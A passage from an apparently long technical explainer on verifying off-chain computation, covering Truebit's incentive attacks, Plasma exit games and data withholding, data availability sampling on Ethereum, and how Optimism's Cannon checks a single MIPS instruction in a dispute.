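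Clément Lesaege found that a solver might bribe miners to discard blocks that didn't produce a forced error. The miners would need the secret string to know which blocks to discard, so the penalty for leaking it also applies to this attack. He also described an attack in which a cartel submits many claims on forced errors, so that the fund pays out little and grows, and then collects an unusually large jackpot. An absolute cap on the payout limits the gain.

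Sina Habibian and Harley Swick noticed that a solver with a forced error could make both of its answers wrong. Verifiers would win the jackpot for rejecting one answer and then have little reason to check the other. In the revised version, verifiers must commit to challenging one answer, the other or both before they know which the solver will put forward.

These repairs are sensible, but they show how many conditions the system depends on. Truebit even needs an accurate estimate of the price of computing. A task giver who offered too little for a difficult task could deter all the honest participants and then submit a false solution under another name. The contract therefore needs a minimum price, set in ether. Because ether's value fluctuates, the minimum has to be updated, which the developers planned to do by hand at first.

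### Rewarding the truth directly

In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) avoid forced errors with what they call the minimal refereed mechanism, which uses two servers and makes it profitable to betray a conspiracy. Each server privately reports the result, the number of steps and a Merkle root over the entire computation. If the reports match, each server gets the cost of the work plus a small profit. If they differ, a short refereed dispute decides who was wrong. The loser gets nothing, and a winner gets more than twice the normal cost.

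Suppose the computation costs $1, a dispute costs a cent and the normal profit is 10 cents. If their reports match, the two servers, Alice and Bob, earn $1.10 each. Kong and colleagues' formula sets the payment for winning a dispute at 2 × $1.01 + 2 × $0.10 = $2.22. Alice and Bob could agree to report the same made-up result and keep $1.10 each without doing any work. But if Bob does the work and reports the truth, he gets $2.22, or $1.21 after his $1.01 in costs. Alice can work this out too, so neither can trust the other to stick to the lie. They prove that, with suitable payments, both servers report truthfully in every equilibrium, and the referee never has to settle a dispute.

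The customer pays $2.20 for this $1 computation, much less than under Truebit's tax. The $1 price has to include the hashing. For a customer with many programs, Kong and colleagues suggest sending most of them to only one server, which nearly halves the overhead.

The proof assumes that Alice and Bob can talk but can't make binding promises. On a blockchain, a contract could bind them by holding deposits from both and punishing whichever of them broke the agreement. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected cartels to use contracts this way. The mechanism also needs two servers with different owners, since it relies on one owner betraying the other. It therefore suits a customer choosing between cloud companies better than an anonymous network.

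Kong and colleagues dismiss Truebit in a sentence, saying that its participants should shirk and answer at random with a small probability. That is true of an ordinary inspection game, but their summary of Truebit leaves out the forced errors, which are meant to prevent this shirking. Kalodner and colleagues raise a much stronger objection.

Mamageishvili and Felten propose another approach, the attention challenge, which tests whether a validator knows the result. The proposer commits to a state root without revealing it and publishes a random challenge. Each validator hashes the challenge together with its own private key and the state root it has computed. If the hash falls below a threshold, the validator has to post a short reply on the base chain. Only the proposer and that validator can work out whether a reply is required, and only if they know the state root, so a lazy validator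 can't tell when to reply. Once the contract has confirmed the root, the proposer can expose anyone who replied wrongly or failed to reply, and the contract takes their deposit.

Suppose that checking costs $1, posting a reply costs $1 and earns $1,000, and missing a reply forfeits a $10,000 deposit. A validator does better by checking if it has to reply to more than about one in 11,000 claims. This threshold is so low mainly because of the penalty. But people would join only if the rewards covered their costs, which takes about one reply per 1,000 claims, ignoring the interest they could have earned on the deposit. At that rate, the system pays roughly the cost of each check, and every validator checks every claim without anyone having to publish a false result.

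The test proves that a validator has the state root, but the validator may have got it from someone else. The test also requires known validators who have posted deposits, as well as extra machinery in the protocol, which Mamageishvili and Felten concede is usually undesirable. *Looking for Attention*, which develops randomised tests of this kind, treats their 2023 version as conceptual. It also argues that penalties for fraud don't by themselves solve the dilemma for an individual validator. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) turn to peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people according to how their reports compare with others'.

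### What rollups rely on instead

Rollups mostly rely on checking by people who would lose money if a false claim were accepted. Teutsch and Reitwießner had allowed for this as a special case: when the stakes are high, interested parties will check claims regardless of the jackpot, and the verification game is enough on its own.

In the original Arbitrum, which Kalodner and colleagues built, whoever created a program also named its managers, any one of whom could block a false result. People with money in the program could serve as managers or appoint somebody they trusted. Kalodner and colleagues also expected companies to offer to act as managers, with a reputation to protect and perhaps legal liability if they failed.

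The inspection game shows why this can work. For someone with $1 million on a rollup, a $1 check is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a total loss. For someone who would only gain a $1,000 reward, the chance of earning it must be more than one in a thousand. An exchange that already runs a copy of the rollup for its own business gets the correct state root at almost no extra cost.

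Free-riding remains possible, especially if the money belongs to thousands of small users who each assume that someone with more at stake is checking. Outsiders hoping for a reward may not do the checking instead. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model with one staked checker and one outsider, the outsider never checks in equilibrium, because it earns money only when the staked checker misses something. The forum post *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think* argues that altruism may be enough for small rollups but that large ones need explicit incentives for checking.

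In practice, the operator often has the clearest reason to check. Base, a rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, lets anyone with the necessary equipment run a challenger, and its documentation says Base may run one too. A challenger run by Base protects users against an outside thief, but they would need an independent one if Base itself were dishonest.

### What became of Truebit

Truebit became a company with a wider range of products. In *Great Things with Great Tech Pod!*, Truebit's announcement for a podcast episode, the company's head of product presents Truebit OS and Verify as tools for checking computations done off the blockchain, including in conventional software. Truebit also had a token, TRU, which an Ethereum contract sold and bought back for ether.

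On 8 January 2026 a thief emptied that contract of 8,535 ether, worth about $26.6 million, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026). Halborn's *Explained the Truebit Hack January 2026* (2026) says the contract was five years old and its source code wasn't public. The thief ordered so many tokens that the contract miscalculated the price. CPO Magazine's *$26 Million Stolen in Truebit Crypto Hack* attributes this to an overflow, in which the result of an addition is too large for the space available and wraps round to a small number. Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* (2026) shows from the transaction that the price came out as zero and the thief received about 240 million TRU. The thief then sold tokens back to the contract at full price and repeated the process with further orders. TRU lost almost all of its value within a day.

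The thief only bought and sold tokens, which didn't involve the verification game. A dispute couldn't have recovered the money, because Ethereum's computers had all correctly executed pricing code that contained an error.

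## Plasma and why the data must be published

A checker needs the inputs to the computation as well as a reason to check it. When the computation is another blockchain, the inputs are the transactions that the chain's operator has collected. If the operator keeps them secret, honest checkers can't check the computation. Plasma, a family of designs that many people in 2017 and 2018 expected to scale Ethereum, failed because of this problem.

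*Plasma* (Poon and Buterin, 2017) proposed chains that would run on top of Ethereum and potentially handle billions of updates per second. A contract on Ethereum holds the users' deposits. A chain's operator gathers transactions into blocks, sends the blocks to the users and posts only a hash of each one on Ethereum. Anyone who has a block and finds an invalid transaction in it can submit a fraud proof, which cancels the block and costs the operator its bond. Poon and Buterin expected to use Truebit's verification game for this. If the operator misbehaves in a way that nobody can prove, users can exit, withdrawing their money through the contract without the operator's help.

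### An exit, step by step

*Minimal Viable Plasma*, a simplified specification that Buterin posted on a research forum, leaves out fraud proofs for blocks and relies on exits alone. As in Bitcoin, a payment destroys the payer's coin and creates new ones. Each coin's position consists of its block and its place within that block. A block can hold up to 65,536 transactions, but the contract stores only their 32-byte Merkle root and the time the root arrived.

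Suppose Alice deposits 2 ether and gets a coin in block 10. In block 20 she pays Bob 1 ether, which destroys her coin and creates a 1-ether coin for each of them. She then tries to withdraw the original 2 ether.

1. Alice sends the contract the transaction that created her old coin, with a membership path to the root of block 10. The path is valid, because the coin did exist.
2. Bob challenges her with the payment from block 20, its membership path and a confirmation signature, which Alice gave him once she had seen the payment in a block.
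3. The contract checks Bob's evidence and cancels the exit. Alice has no possible response to a genuine later spend.
4. If nobody had challenged her, the exit would have joined a queue ordered by the coins' positions. The contract pays out exits that are more than 14 days old, always starting with the earliest position.

Some designs do allow a response. In Poon and Buterin's scheme for group exits, an objector can post a bond and assert without proof that a coin has been spent. If the coin's owner posts a bond in response, the objector must produce the signed payment or the objection fails.

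The queue protects users against an operator who creates coins with no deposit behind them. Suppose users own 100 ether in coins from blocks 1 to 49, and the operator gives himself such a coin worth 100 ether in block 50. Nobody can challenge his exit by showing that he later spent the coin, because he hasn't. But the users' coins have earlier positions, so if they all exit in time, the contract pays them first and has nothing left for him.

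Users have seven days to react. When someone exits with a coin more than a week old, the contract treats the coin as coming from the oldest block less than a week old, so there is time to challenge the exit. A user who reacts on the eighth day is therefore behind the operator in the queue. Everyone with money on the chain has to check it at least once a week, whereas a rollup's users can rely on a single honest challenger.

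### Other versions of Plasma

*More Viable Plasma*, by Jones and Fichter, removes the confirmation signature so that users don't have to sign every payment twice, but the exit game can then take two challenge periods instead of one.

Plasma Cash gives each deposit a serial number and treats it as a separate coin that nobody can split or merge. Users only have to track their own coins, and an invented coin can't use up the money behind anyone else's. But whoever receives a coin needs its entire history. If a challenger cites an earlier owner, the current owner has to respond with the payment in which that owner gave the coin away.

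*Lower Bounds for Off-Chain Protocols* (Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues, 2020) proves that this protection isn't possible with ordinary divisible money. In every Plasma system, either an attacker can force honest users to send large amounts of data to the base chain, or an honest user who wants to leave may have to send a lot of data quickly. Plasma Cash has the second problem, because someone with 1,000 coins has to exit with each of them.

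### When the operator withholds a block

Suppose the operator posts the root of block 50 but doesn't send the block to anybody. Without the transactions, users can't compute the new balances, and they can't build a fraud proof, because it would have to include the invalid transaction. They also can't tell from the root whether the operator's server crashed or he gave himself 100 ether. As *Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (2021) points out, the absence of a fraud proof can mean either that a block is valid or that nobody could check it.

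The one-honest-server assumption fails here even if thousands of honest people have fast computers and plenty of money. They can only leave, and they must all do so in the same week.

How long this takes depends on the base chain. Ethereum now produces a block every twelve seconds, with room for 60 million gas. Assuming an exit uses 100,000 gas, which is reasonable for a transaction that checks a membership path and stores a record, one block can hold 600 exits and a day's blocks can hold 4.32 million. Other users need block space too, so the table also shows the case where exits get only a tenth of it.

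| Coins to withdraw | Exits fill every block | Exits get a tenth of each block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10 million | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 100 million | 23 days | 7.6 months |

About 30 million coins could exit within the seven days if exits used all the block space, or 3 million if they used a tenth of it. In early 2018, when blocks held about 8 million gas and came roughly every 15 seconds, the figures would have been about 3.2 million and 320,000. The planned 200-million gas limit would raise today's figures to about 100 million and 10 million.

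Everyone would also be bidding for the same space. One participant in the forum discussion of *Minimal Viable Plasma* worried that an exit that normally cost $1 might cost $10 in a rush. Anyone with less than $10 on the chain would then do better to abandon the money. Someone, apparently Buterin, replied that this was the fundamental flaw in all such systems and estimated that it would limit Plasma to 100 to 1,000 times the base chain's capacity. That is still a big improvement, but far short of billions of updates per second.

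Poon and Buterin had planned for mass exits by letting one person organise a joint exit for many users. The organiser lists the coins in a bitmap, which takes one or two bits per coin, so a million coins fit into 125 to 250 kilobytes. But the organiser also has to collect every participant's signature twice and put up a massive bond. Anyone can dispute the list, so the exit may take many weeks to become final, and Poon and Buterin call it a last resort.

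### Why nobody can prove that data is missing

Punishing the operator would be better, but withholding leaves no evidence. When a server reports a false state, the error stays in the record and anyone can check it a month later. But an operator who withholds a block can publish it at any time, and the block then looks as though it had always been public.

Suppose Carol can't download block 50 and raises an alarm at 12:05. At 12:10 the block is available to everyone. The operator may have released it only after her alarm, or it may have been available all along and Carol lied or had a bad connection. Anyone who starts looking at 12:10 can't tell which happened, and a contract can't check at all because it has no way to download anything.

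This makes it impossible to get the incentives right. If the contract pays people for raising alarms, they can earn money from false alarms about available blocks. If it fines them whenever the data turns up, the operator can withhold a block, wait for an honest user to complain and then release it, so that the user is fined. After a few rounds, nobody will complain, and the operator can withhold a block for good. If the contract neither pays nor fines anyone, attackers can flood the system with false alarms. Feist (2019) concludes in *Primer on data availability checks* that an alarm mechanism mostly gives attackers a way to overload the system.

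The contract could instead make the operator publish the block on Ethereum whenever somebody complains. This would work, but publishing a large block is expensive, and Poon and Buterin rejected the idea because it was unclear who should pay. Dziembowski and colleagues identify the same difficulty in their attacks on Plasma generally, where the contract can't determine who is at fault and so can't charge them for the transactions.

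### Putting all the data on Ethereum

Rollups avoid the argument by publishing every transaction on Ethereum. The contract accepts claims only about transactions whose data is already there, so anyone can recompute the state without the operator's cooperation.

Publishing the transactions on Ethereum gives up much of Plasma's efficiency. If a compressed transaction takes up 100 bytes, a full block of 65,536 transactions needs about 6.6 million bytes on Ethereum instead of 32. But users no longer have to check the chain every week or store the history of their coins.

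A rollup can also run any program. An exit game relies on each coin's owner to defend it, which works for payments, but the money in a shared exchange or lending pool has no single owner to defend it. Buterin (2023), in *Exit games for EVM validiums*, says rollups largely replaced Plasma mainly because of how much data Plasma users had to store and how hard it was to extend Plasma beyond payments. *The Life and Death of Plasma* describes a quick change, in which people hailed rollups as the best solution and Plasma seemed to have been forgotten. The team behind Plasma Group went on to build Optimism, according to the glossary of Spark, a payments company.

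Early rollups put their data in calldata, the part of an Ethereum transaction that carries input for a contract. Calldata uses gas and becomes part of Ethereum's permanent history, so rollups were paying for long-term storage they didn't need. Since March 2024 they have been able to use blobs instead. A blob is a 128-kilobyte package of data with its own fee, and Ethereum's nodes can delete it after a while. Contracts can't read a blob, but they can read a short commitment to it. In a dispute, one side supplies the relevant piece of the blob and proves that it matches the commitment. The full block of 65,536 transactions would fit into 50 blobs.

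Ethereum's rules require nodes to keep blobs for 4,096 epochs of 6.4 minutes each, or about 18 days. That period has to be long enough for someone to notice a false claim and win the dispute about it. On Arbitrum Nova, a sister chain of Arbitrum One, the challenge window lasts 6 days and 8 hours, and a dispute takes 12 days and 17 hours if both sides move as slowly as possible, according to L2BEAT's *Arbitrum Nova* page. That leaves five and a half days to spare if the proposer posts its claim promptly.

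If a claim comes late, Ethereum's nodes may already have deleted the oldest blobs. This can happen on Nova, where normally only approved proposers can post claims and outsiders have to wait until those proposers have been inactive for 28 days. The deleted data is then available only if someone else kept a copy. It doesn't matter who, because anyone can check the copy against the commitment, which stays on Ethereum.

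### Checking availability by sampling

When Ethereum introduced blobs, every node still had to download all of them (Wagner and Zapico, *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS*), which kept the number of blobs small. Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin had already designed a way for a node to check that a block's data is available while downloading very little of it, in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018).

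A node can detect a publisher who withholds half of a block by requesting a few random pieces, but a dishonest publisher needs to hide only a single transaction. If 100 bytes are missing from a block of 10 million bytes, a node that requests 100 random 100-byte pieces has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing.

So the publisher first has to extend the block with an erasure code, which adds redundant pieces that people can use to recover missing ones. Suppose the block consists of the numbers 3 and 5. The publisher draws a straight line with height 3 at position 0 and height 5 at position 1, and reads off two more values, 7 at position 2 and 9 at position 3. Any two of the four numbers determine the line and therefore the block. To hide either of the original numbers, the publisher has to withhold three of the four. A Reed–Solomon code does the same for longer blocks, using a polynomial instead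 of a line. It turns k pieces into 2k, and any k of them are enough to recover the rest. Hiding even one byte therefore means withholding more than half of the pieces, so each random request has at least an even chance of hitting a missing piece.

A dishonest publisher might also fill the extra pieces with nonsense, so that most of the data is available but nobody can recover the block from it. Proving this takes as much data as the original block, which is too much for a weak client. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore arrange the block in a k by k square of pieces and extend both the rows and the columns to make a 2k by 2k square. A proof of bad encoding then needs only one row or column.

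The square also makes withholding a little easier. To hide one piece, the publisher must withhold at least k + 1 pieces in its row, or people could recover it from the others. But they could recover each of those pieces from its own column, so the publisher must withhold k + 1 pieces in each of k + 1 columns. That is (k + 1)² pieces out of 4k², or slightly more than a quarter. A random request therefore misses the withheld pieces at most about three quarters of the time, and s requests all miss them with probability about (3/4)^s. For 15 requests this is 1.3%, and for 30 it is about one in 5,600.

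For a block of about a megabyte, the header is 4,224 bytes and each sample is 368 bytes, including its membership path. A client that takes 15 samples downloads less than 10 kilobytes. A proof that a row or column is wrongly encoded is about 27 kilobytes.

The guarantee depends on how many clients there are. A publisher could answer the first few clients' requests and stop just before releasing enough pieces for anyone to rebuild the block. Those clients would wrongly accept the block. If k is 64 and each client takes 20 samples, 1,129 clients are needed for a 99% chance that together they collect enough pieces. Al-Bassam and colleagues also suggest sending requests anonymously, so that the publisher can't choose which clients to deceive. Their clients still rely on at least one honest full node to rebuild the block, check the transactions and send out a fraud proof if one is invalid.

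Sampling doesn't fully solve Plasma's data availability problem. A small chain may have too few clients for it to work, and a post in the forum thread *Erasure coding (Reed-Solomon) for Plasma data availability* notes that an operator could supply only the pieces requested. Even if users found out that a block was missing, they couldn't prove it to the contract. Sampling is much more useful when the base chain's validators do it, because they can reject any block whose data they can't obtain, so the contract never has to determine whether the data exists.

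### Sampling on Ethereum

Celestia, a blockchain built to store data for other chains, made sampling central to its design, as Neu (2022) describes in *Data Availability Sampling*. Ethereum added a version called PeerDAS in its Fusaka upgrade on 3 December 2025. According to the Ethereum Foundation, this increased theoretical blob capacity eightfold.

PeerDAS treats each blob as one row of a table and doubles its length with a Reed–Solomon code. Validators download random columns instead of the whole table. Each column comes with a cryptographic proof that it matches the commitments to the blobs, so validators can detect an incorrect extension without fraud proofs. Since the code extends only the rows, a publisher must withhold more than half of the columns to make the data unrecoverable. A node that samples eight columns would fail to detect this withholding less than 0.4% of the time. Wagner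 and Zapico say Ethereum's developers eventually want to extend the columns as well, so that nodes can sample single cells.

Before Fusaka, Ethereum had a target of six blobs per block and a maximum of nine. The first increase, in December 2025, raised the target to 10 and the maximum to 15, according to the official record in Ethereum Improvement Proposals. A second, on 7 January 2026, raised them to 14 and 21. At 100 bytes per transaction, 14 blobs every twelve seconds can hold about 1,500 transactions per second across all rollups.

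*Block & Blob Propagation with PeerDAS* expressed hope for a target of 48 blobs per block and a maximum of 72 within 2026. But *Blob Analysis after Fusaka and BPO Updates* found that rollups weren't using enough space to reach the existing target of 14, and that the typical number of blobs per block had fallen since the first increase. Ethereum also missed between 0.77% and 1.79% of blocks with 16 or more blobs, compared with about 0.5% of those with fewer. The analysis recommended no further increases until the miss rate fell and there was demand for the space already available.

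### Committees and a possible return of Plasma

Some chains save money by storing their data with a committee instead. The members sign a certificate confirming that they have the data, and anyone who needs to know whether it is available checks their signatures. *Understanding Data Availability Sampling* gives the example of a committee of ten whose certificates need eight signatures. Eight dishonest members could certify data they never release, and three who refuse to sign could stop the committee from certifying anything. A commenter on *Minimal Viable Plasma* had raised a similar objection to using randomly chosen notaries for Plasma, because the operator might collude with a majority of them.

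Arbitrum Nova relied on a committee until 31 August 2026 and now publishes its data in blobs, according to L2BEAT. The change is weak evidence against committees, because Arbitrum's token holders had voted to reduce Nova to a maintenance state and its users are being encouraged to move to Arbitrum One.

A validity proof doesn't remove the need to publish data either. It stops an operator from inventing money, but Al-Bassam and colleagues point out that an operator who withholds data can still prevent users from building the membership paths they need to spend their money. Their accounts could remain frozen forever.

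Buterin nevertheless argued in 2023 that validity proofs were a reason to reconsider Plasma. If every block comes with a proof that its transactions are valid, users no longer have to store a long history to show that their coins are genuine, and an exit game only has to establish whether someone has spent the coin since. This could make Plasma cheap and practical for payments, with almost no data on Ethereum. Users would still have to leave if the operator withheld a block, but the operator could no longer hide an invented coin in it.

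## Cannon: how a contract checks one machine instruction

Once a rollup's transactions are on Ethereum, anyone can recompute its state, and bisection can narrow a disagreement about the result to a single step. The contract then executes that step itself, so each step must be small enough for it to handle.

In Optimism's first design, which it abandoned in 2021, a step was a whole transaction. A contract on Ethereum re-executed the disputed transaction in full. This took only one round, but the rollup had to publish a state root after every transaction, and somebody had to load all the balances and contracts that the transaction used onto Ethereum before the contract could begin. The transaction also had to fit within Ethereum's gas limit. A program re-executed on Ethereum would read Ethereum's current block number and time, not the rollup's at the time of the transaction, so developers had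 to use a modified compiler that replaced the instructions that read these values with calls to a special contract.

Optimism's current machine, Cannon, has much smaller steps. Optimism compiles the software that computes the rollup's state into instructions for MIPS, a family of simple processors from the 1980s, and each step is one instruction. An instruction might add two numbers, copy a word from memory or jump to another part of the program. This makes the computation far longer, but doubling its length adds only one comparison to a dispute. The contract's source code on Etherscan, a site for looking up Ethereum data, has rules for only about 95 kinds of instruction.

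Cannon consists of an emulator, which servers run on their own computers, and a contract, MIPS64.sol, which runs on Ethereum. The emulator executes the whole program, while the contract executes a single instruction. Both must produce the same result for that instruction.

### The fault proof program

Cannon runs the fault proof program, which checks a claimed root against the data on Ethereum. The program starts with the hash of an Ethereum block, the last rollup root that both sides accept, the disputed root, the disputed block's number and the chain ID. It then finds the transactions the sequencer published, executes them and computes the correct root. The two sides have already narrowed their dispute to one rollup block, so the program only processes that block.

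The program ends with exit code 0 if the disputed root is correct and 1 if it isn't. Any other code means the program crashed, and the claim also fails. Base's *Fault Proof* specification justifies this by putting safety ahead of liveness. A crash can block an honest withdrawal, but it can't by itself get a fraudulent root accepted.

Optimism originally used op-program, a Go program based on the software its nodes ran at the time. It later added Kona, an alternative written in Rust, and *Upgrade 19* made Kona the main program for withdrawals. The upgrade took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Optimism's list of notices. Support for op-program had ended on 31 May.

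### The pre-image oracle

Cannon has no disk or network connection, but the program it runs needs Ethereum blocks, the rollup's transactions and parts of the rollup's old state. The program obtains this data by hash from a component called the pre-image oracle. A hash's pre-image is the data that produces it.

The program starts with the hash of an Ethereum block and requests the matching header. The header contains the hash of the previous block and a root that commits to the block's transactions, so the program can request the previous header and the transactions next. One hash is therefore enough to authenticate all of Ethereum's earlier history.

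A companion program on a server's computer fetches whatever Kona requests. On Ethereum, a contract holds the data, and anyone can add to it. The contract hashes each submission itself and stores it under that hash, so nobody can store false data under the hash of the real data. A dispute needs very little of this data on Ethereum, because one instruction reads at most eight bytes from the oracle and anything the program read earlier is already in the machine's memory.

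Some pre-images are too large for one transaction. Base's *Fault Dispute Game* describes how a submitter can send one in 136-byte pieces, along with the claimed internal state of the hash function after each piece. The contract accepts these claims unless someone objects within a set period. Much as in the main dispute, the objector identifies one incorrect piece, and the contract carries out only that part of the hashing.

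The oracle also supplies the results of cryptographic calculations that would take far too many MIPS instructions. Ethereum has built-in operations for these, called precompiles. When the program needs one, it requests the result from the oracle, and in a dispute the oracle contract runs the operation on Ethereum. The security firm Spearbit (2024) reviewed Optimism's dispute contracts and found that if the operation ran out of gas, the failure would overwrite a correct result already in the oracle. Requests now include the amount of gas the operation needs, so the contract can make sure it finishes.

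This shortcut makes the rollup's rules depend on Ethereum's limits. One precompile calculates pairings, an operation on elliptic curves that many validity proofs use. Optimism used to allow up to 427 pairs of inputs per call. A call that size currently uses about 14.6 million gas on Ethereum, close to the cap of 16.78 million per transaction, and Ethereum's developers are considering raising the amount of gas required. If a call no longer fitted into a transaction, nobody could prove its result in a dispute. Upgrade 19 therefore reduced the maximum to 300 pairs, or about 10.2 million gas.

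### One load instruction, from claim to verdict

Cannon's memory has 2^64 bytes, and a Merkle tree with 59 levels of hashing and 32 bytes in each leaf covers all of it (2^59 × 32 = 2^64). No server could store that much, but almost all of the memory is empty. The emulator calculates the hash of an empty region once for each level and reuses it, so it only has to build the parts of the tree that cover memory the program has written to.

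Suppose the disputed instruction is a load that copies eight bytes from memory into register 8, one of the processor's 32 small storage slots. The instruction specifies the address as the number in register 9 plus 16. Register 9 contains 4,096, so the address is 4,112, where the memory holds the number 55. A thief claims that register 8 contains 56 after this step. After bisection, both sides accept the hash of the state before the step but disagree about the hash after it.

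The challenger calls the dispute contract, says which claim it is attacking and submits the following data.

| Data | Size in bytes | What it must match |
|---|---|---|
| Machine state, including the memory root and step counter | 188 | The accepted hash of the state before the step |
| Record of the current thread, including its registers and position in the program | 298 | A hash in the machine state, when combined with the next item |
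| Hash of the other threads in the same stack | 32 | The same hash, when combined with the thread record |
| Memory containing the instruction, with its membership path | 1,920 | The memory root |
| Memory containing the number 55, with its membership path | 1,920 | The memory root |

This comes to 4,358 bytes, however much memory the program uses. The check then proceeds as follows.

1. The dispute contract hashes the machine state and confirms that it matches the accepted hash. It passes the data to MIPS64.sol.
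2. MIPS64.sol checks the thread record and finds the address of the next instruction in it.
3. It checks the membership path for that address and reads the instruction. The first six bits identify it as an eight-byte load, and the rest specify the two registers and the number 16.
4. It adds 16 to 4,096 and checks the membership path for address 4,112. The address determines whether each hash in the path goes on the left or the right, so the challenger can't substitute a path from elsewhere in memory.
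5. It copies 55 into register 8, moves on to the next instruction and computes the hash of the new state.
6. The dispute contract compares this hash with the thief's. They differ, so the challenge succeeds.

If the challenger had submitted 56 as the contents of memory, the transaction would have failed. Checking the two paths takes 118 hashes, which use about 5,000 gas. An instruction that writes to memory takes 59 more hashes, because the contract has to compute a new root. Interpreting the instruction and submitting the data use more gas, but the step fits easily into one transaction.

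MIPS64.sol also replaces the first byte of the state's hash with a status code. The code is 0 if the program has accepted the root, 1 if it has rejected the root, 2 if it has crashed and 3 if it is still running. Optimism explains that without this code, somebody could dispute a correct root while submitting the final hash of a run that had accepted it.

### Making every run identical

Bisection needs a deterministic machine, so nothing in Cannon can depend on the computer that runs it. Kona is built to take the same steps given the same inputs. Cannon also has to replace everything an ordinary operating system would provide, because the contract has no operating system to call.

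Programs normally request such services through system calls. Cannon supports a few, including requests for memory and for data from the oracle. It ignores 31 others, returning zero as if they had succeeded. The original 32-bit contract also returned zero for calls it didn't recognise, but the current contract rejects the step so that unexpected behaviour can't go unnoticed.

Threads are harder to make deterministic. They are separate sequences of instructions within one program, and an operating system switches between them at times that depend on what else the computer is doing. Cannon originally allowed only one thread. Its developers added more to support garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory, according to Base's article on the new version. Cannon's threads take turns in a fixed order, which for four threads is 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, repeated. A thread's turn ends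 when it pauses, or after 100,000 steps if it doesn't.

Cannon's clock counts steps instead of seconds, with 10 million steps to the second, so after 25 million steps it reads 2.5 seconds on every computer. If a program requests the time of day, the deployed contract always returns zero. Cannon also uses a fixed formula to compute random numbers from the step count. These numbers look random but are entirely predictable. Disputes require this predictability, though it would make the numbers unsafe for generating passwords.

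The 32-bit version of Cannon could address only about 4.3 billion bytes of memory. A program that needed more would have crashed, causing a correct claim to fail. The 64-bit version removes this limit in practice, but each server still needs enough physical memory for what the program uses. Cannon normally assigns new memory in order from a fixed starting point, so the same data ends up at the same address on every server.

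Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers, causes trouble because processors can differ in small details, such as the bits they use for an undefined result. Ethereum's own machine handles only integers. Cannon's contract has no floating-point instructions at all and rejects any it encounters, so a compiler must convert such arithmetic into integer instructions. (Neural networks consist largely of floating-point arithmetic, which makes them much harder to referee.)

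On MIPS, the instruction after a jump runs before the jump takes effect, and the official rules don't define what happens if that instruction is also a jump. Two emulators could reasonably handle this case differently, so Base's *Cannon Fault Proof VM*, the machine's specification, requires both of Cannon's halves to reject the step.

### Arbitrum's and Cartesi's machines

Cannon runs a special program that nodes don't use in their everyday work, while Arbitrum uses the same Go code for everyday work and disputes. According to Arbitrum's *Deterministic Proving*, Arbitrum prepares this code for disputes by compiling it to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format originally designed for web browsers, and then translating that into its own instruction set, WAVM. It replaces floating-point operations with calls to a software library that uses only integers.

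The translation lets Arbitrum use instructions that suit its contract, but the contract then relies on the translator. Arbitrum's *OSP Assumptions* lists conditions that the one-step checker assumes, including that the WAVM code comes from valid WebAssembly. If the checker detects a situation that should be impossible, it puts the machine into an error state, which gives Arbitrum's governance a chance to repair the system. A situation of this kind that the checker can't detect could cause a security failure.

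The Cartesi Machine emulates an entire computer that can run Linux. Its processor is based on RISC-V, a modern design with an open specification. A program's system calls go to Linux, which consists of ordinary instructions that the referee can check one at a time, so developers can use standard Linux software without adapting it to a short list of permitted calls. But the referee also needs rules for the processor features that Linux relies on, such as memory protection. Optimism cites this complexity as a reason for Asterisc, its own smaller RISC-V machine. Asterisc was also meant to offer threads and 64-bit memory, which Cannon lacked but has since gained.

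### What users still have to trust

The contract checks that the machine followed its instructions, so it can't detect whether a compiler produced the wrong instructions. Base's specification gives the example of a programmer who writes "input + 1" and a faulty compiler that produces instructions for "input + 2". Cannon would prove the result of "input + 2" because the machine followed those instructions correctly. The specification leaves it to developers to catch such errors by testing the compiled program on many inputs.

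If the contract executes an instruction incorrectly but the emulator executes it correctly, an honest server will have the correct hash and still lose the dispute. If both make the same error, the honest server will win, but the program may compute the wrong root.

Auditors have found several errors of this kind. *Offchain Nitro Security Assessment* (2022), which the security firm Trail of Bits completed before Arbitrum launched its current system, reported five problems with WAVM. In three of them, the emulator and the contract behaved differently when converting between number types, when reporting errors and when a program used an out-of-range index. The other two were missing checks in the contract, one on how deeply blocks of code could be nested and one on the destinations of jumps. Coinbase Protocol Security's *MT64Cannon Security Review* (2025) found that the 64-bit Cannon contract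 incorrectly implemented two instructions that shift a number's bits to the left. The reviewers rated this as medium severity and all their other findings as informational. Errors in such basic instructions are a little worrying, since an attacker needs only one faulty instruction that a real run can reach.

Users must also trust that the dispute contract is checking runs of the right program. The contract stores the hash of the machine's starting state, which Optimism calls the absolute prestate and which has the program already in memory. The hash for Upgrade 19 begins with 03, the status code for an unfinished run. Changing a single instruction would change the hash, so anyone can download the source code, rebuild the program with one command and check that the hashes match. A match proves which program is in use, but somebody still has to read the code to find out whether it is correct.

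The hash must change whenever the rollup's rules do, and each change can introduce mistakes. Optimism warns operators of chains with custom settings that a faulty build may leave out their chain and produce the standard hash instead, without any error message. Cantina's *Layer 2 audit for Optimism Prestate Update* describes a review of one such change, which also fixed the handling of data from blobs. According to L2BEAT, each claim on Arbitrum records the hash of the program in force when the claim was made, so an upgrade doesn't change the rules for disputes about older claims.

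Finally, the program has to agree with the software that nodes run. If a rare transaction makes a node compute one root and Kona another, an honest proposer will post the node's root and lose its bond, because the contract enforces Kona's result. Optimism has made this less likely by moving its nodes to op-reth, execution software that it also lists as a component of Kona. But an error in op-reth could now affect the nodes and the referee in the same way, and then no disagreement would reveal it.

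Base's specification recommends using several proof systems or compilers to limit the damage from an error in any one of them. Optimism had some of this protection while it supported both op-program and Kona, which are written in different languages and use different execution software. But both programs ran on Cannon, so having two did not protect against a faulty instruction in MIPS64.sol.

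## Optimism's dispute game: clocks, bonds and moves

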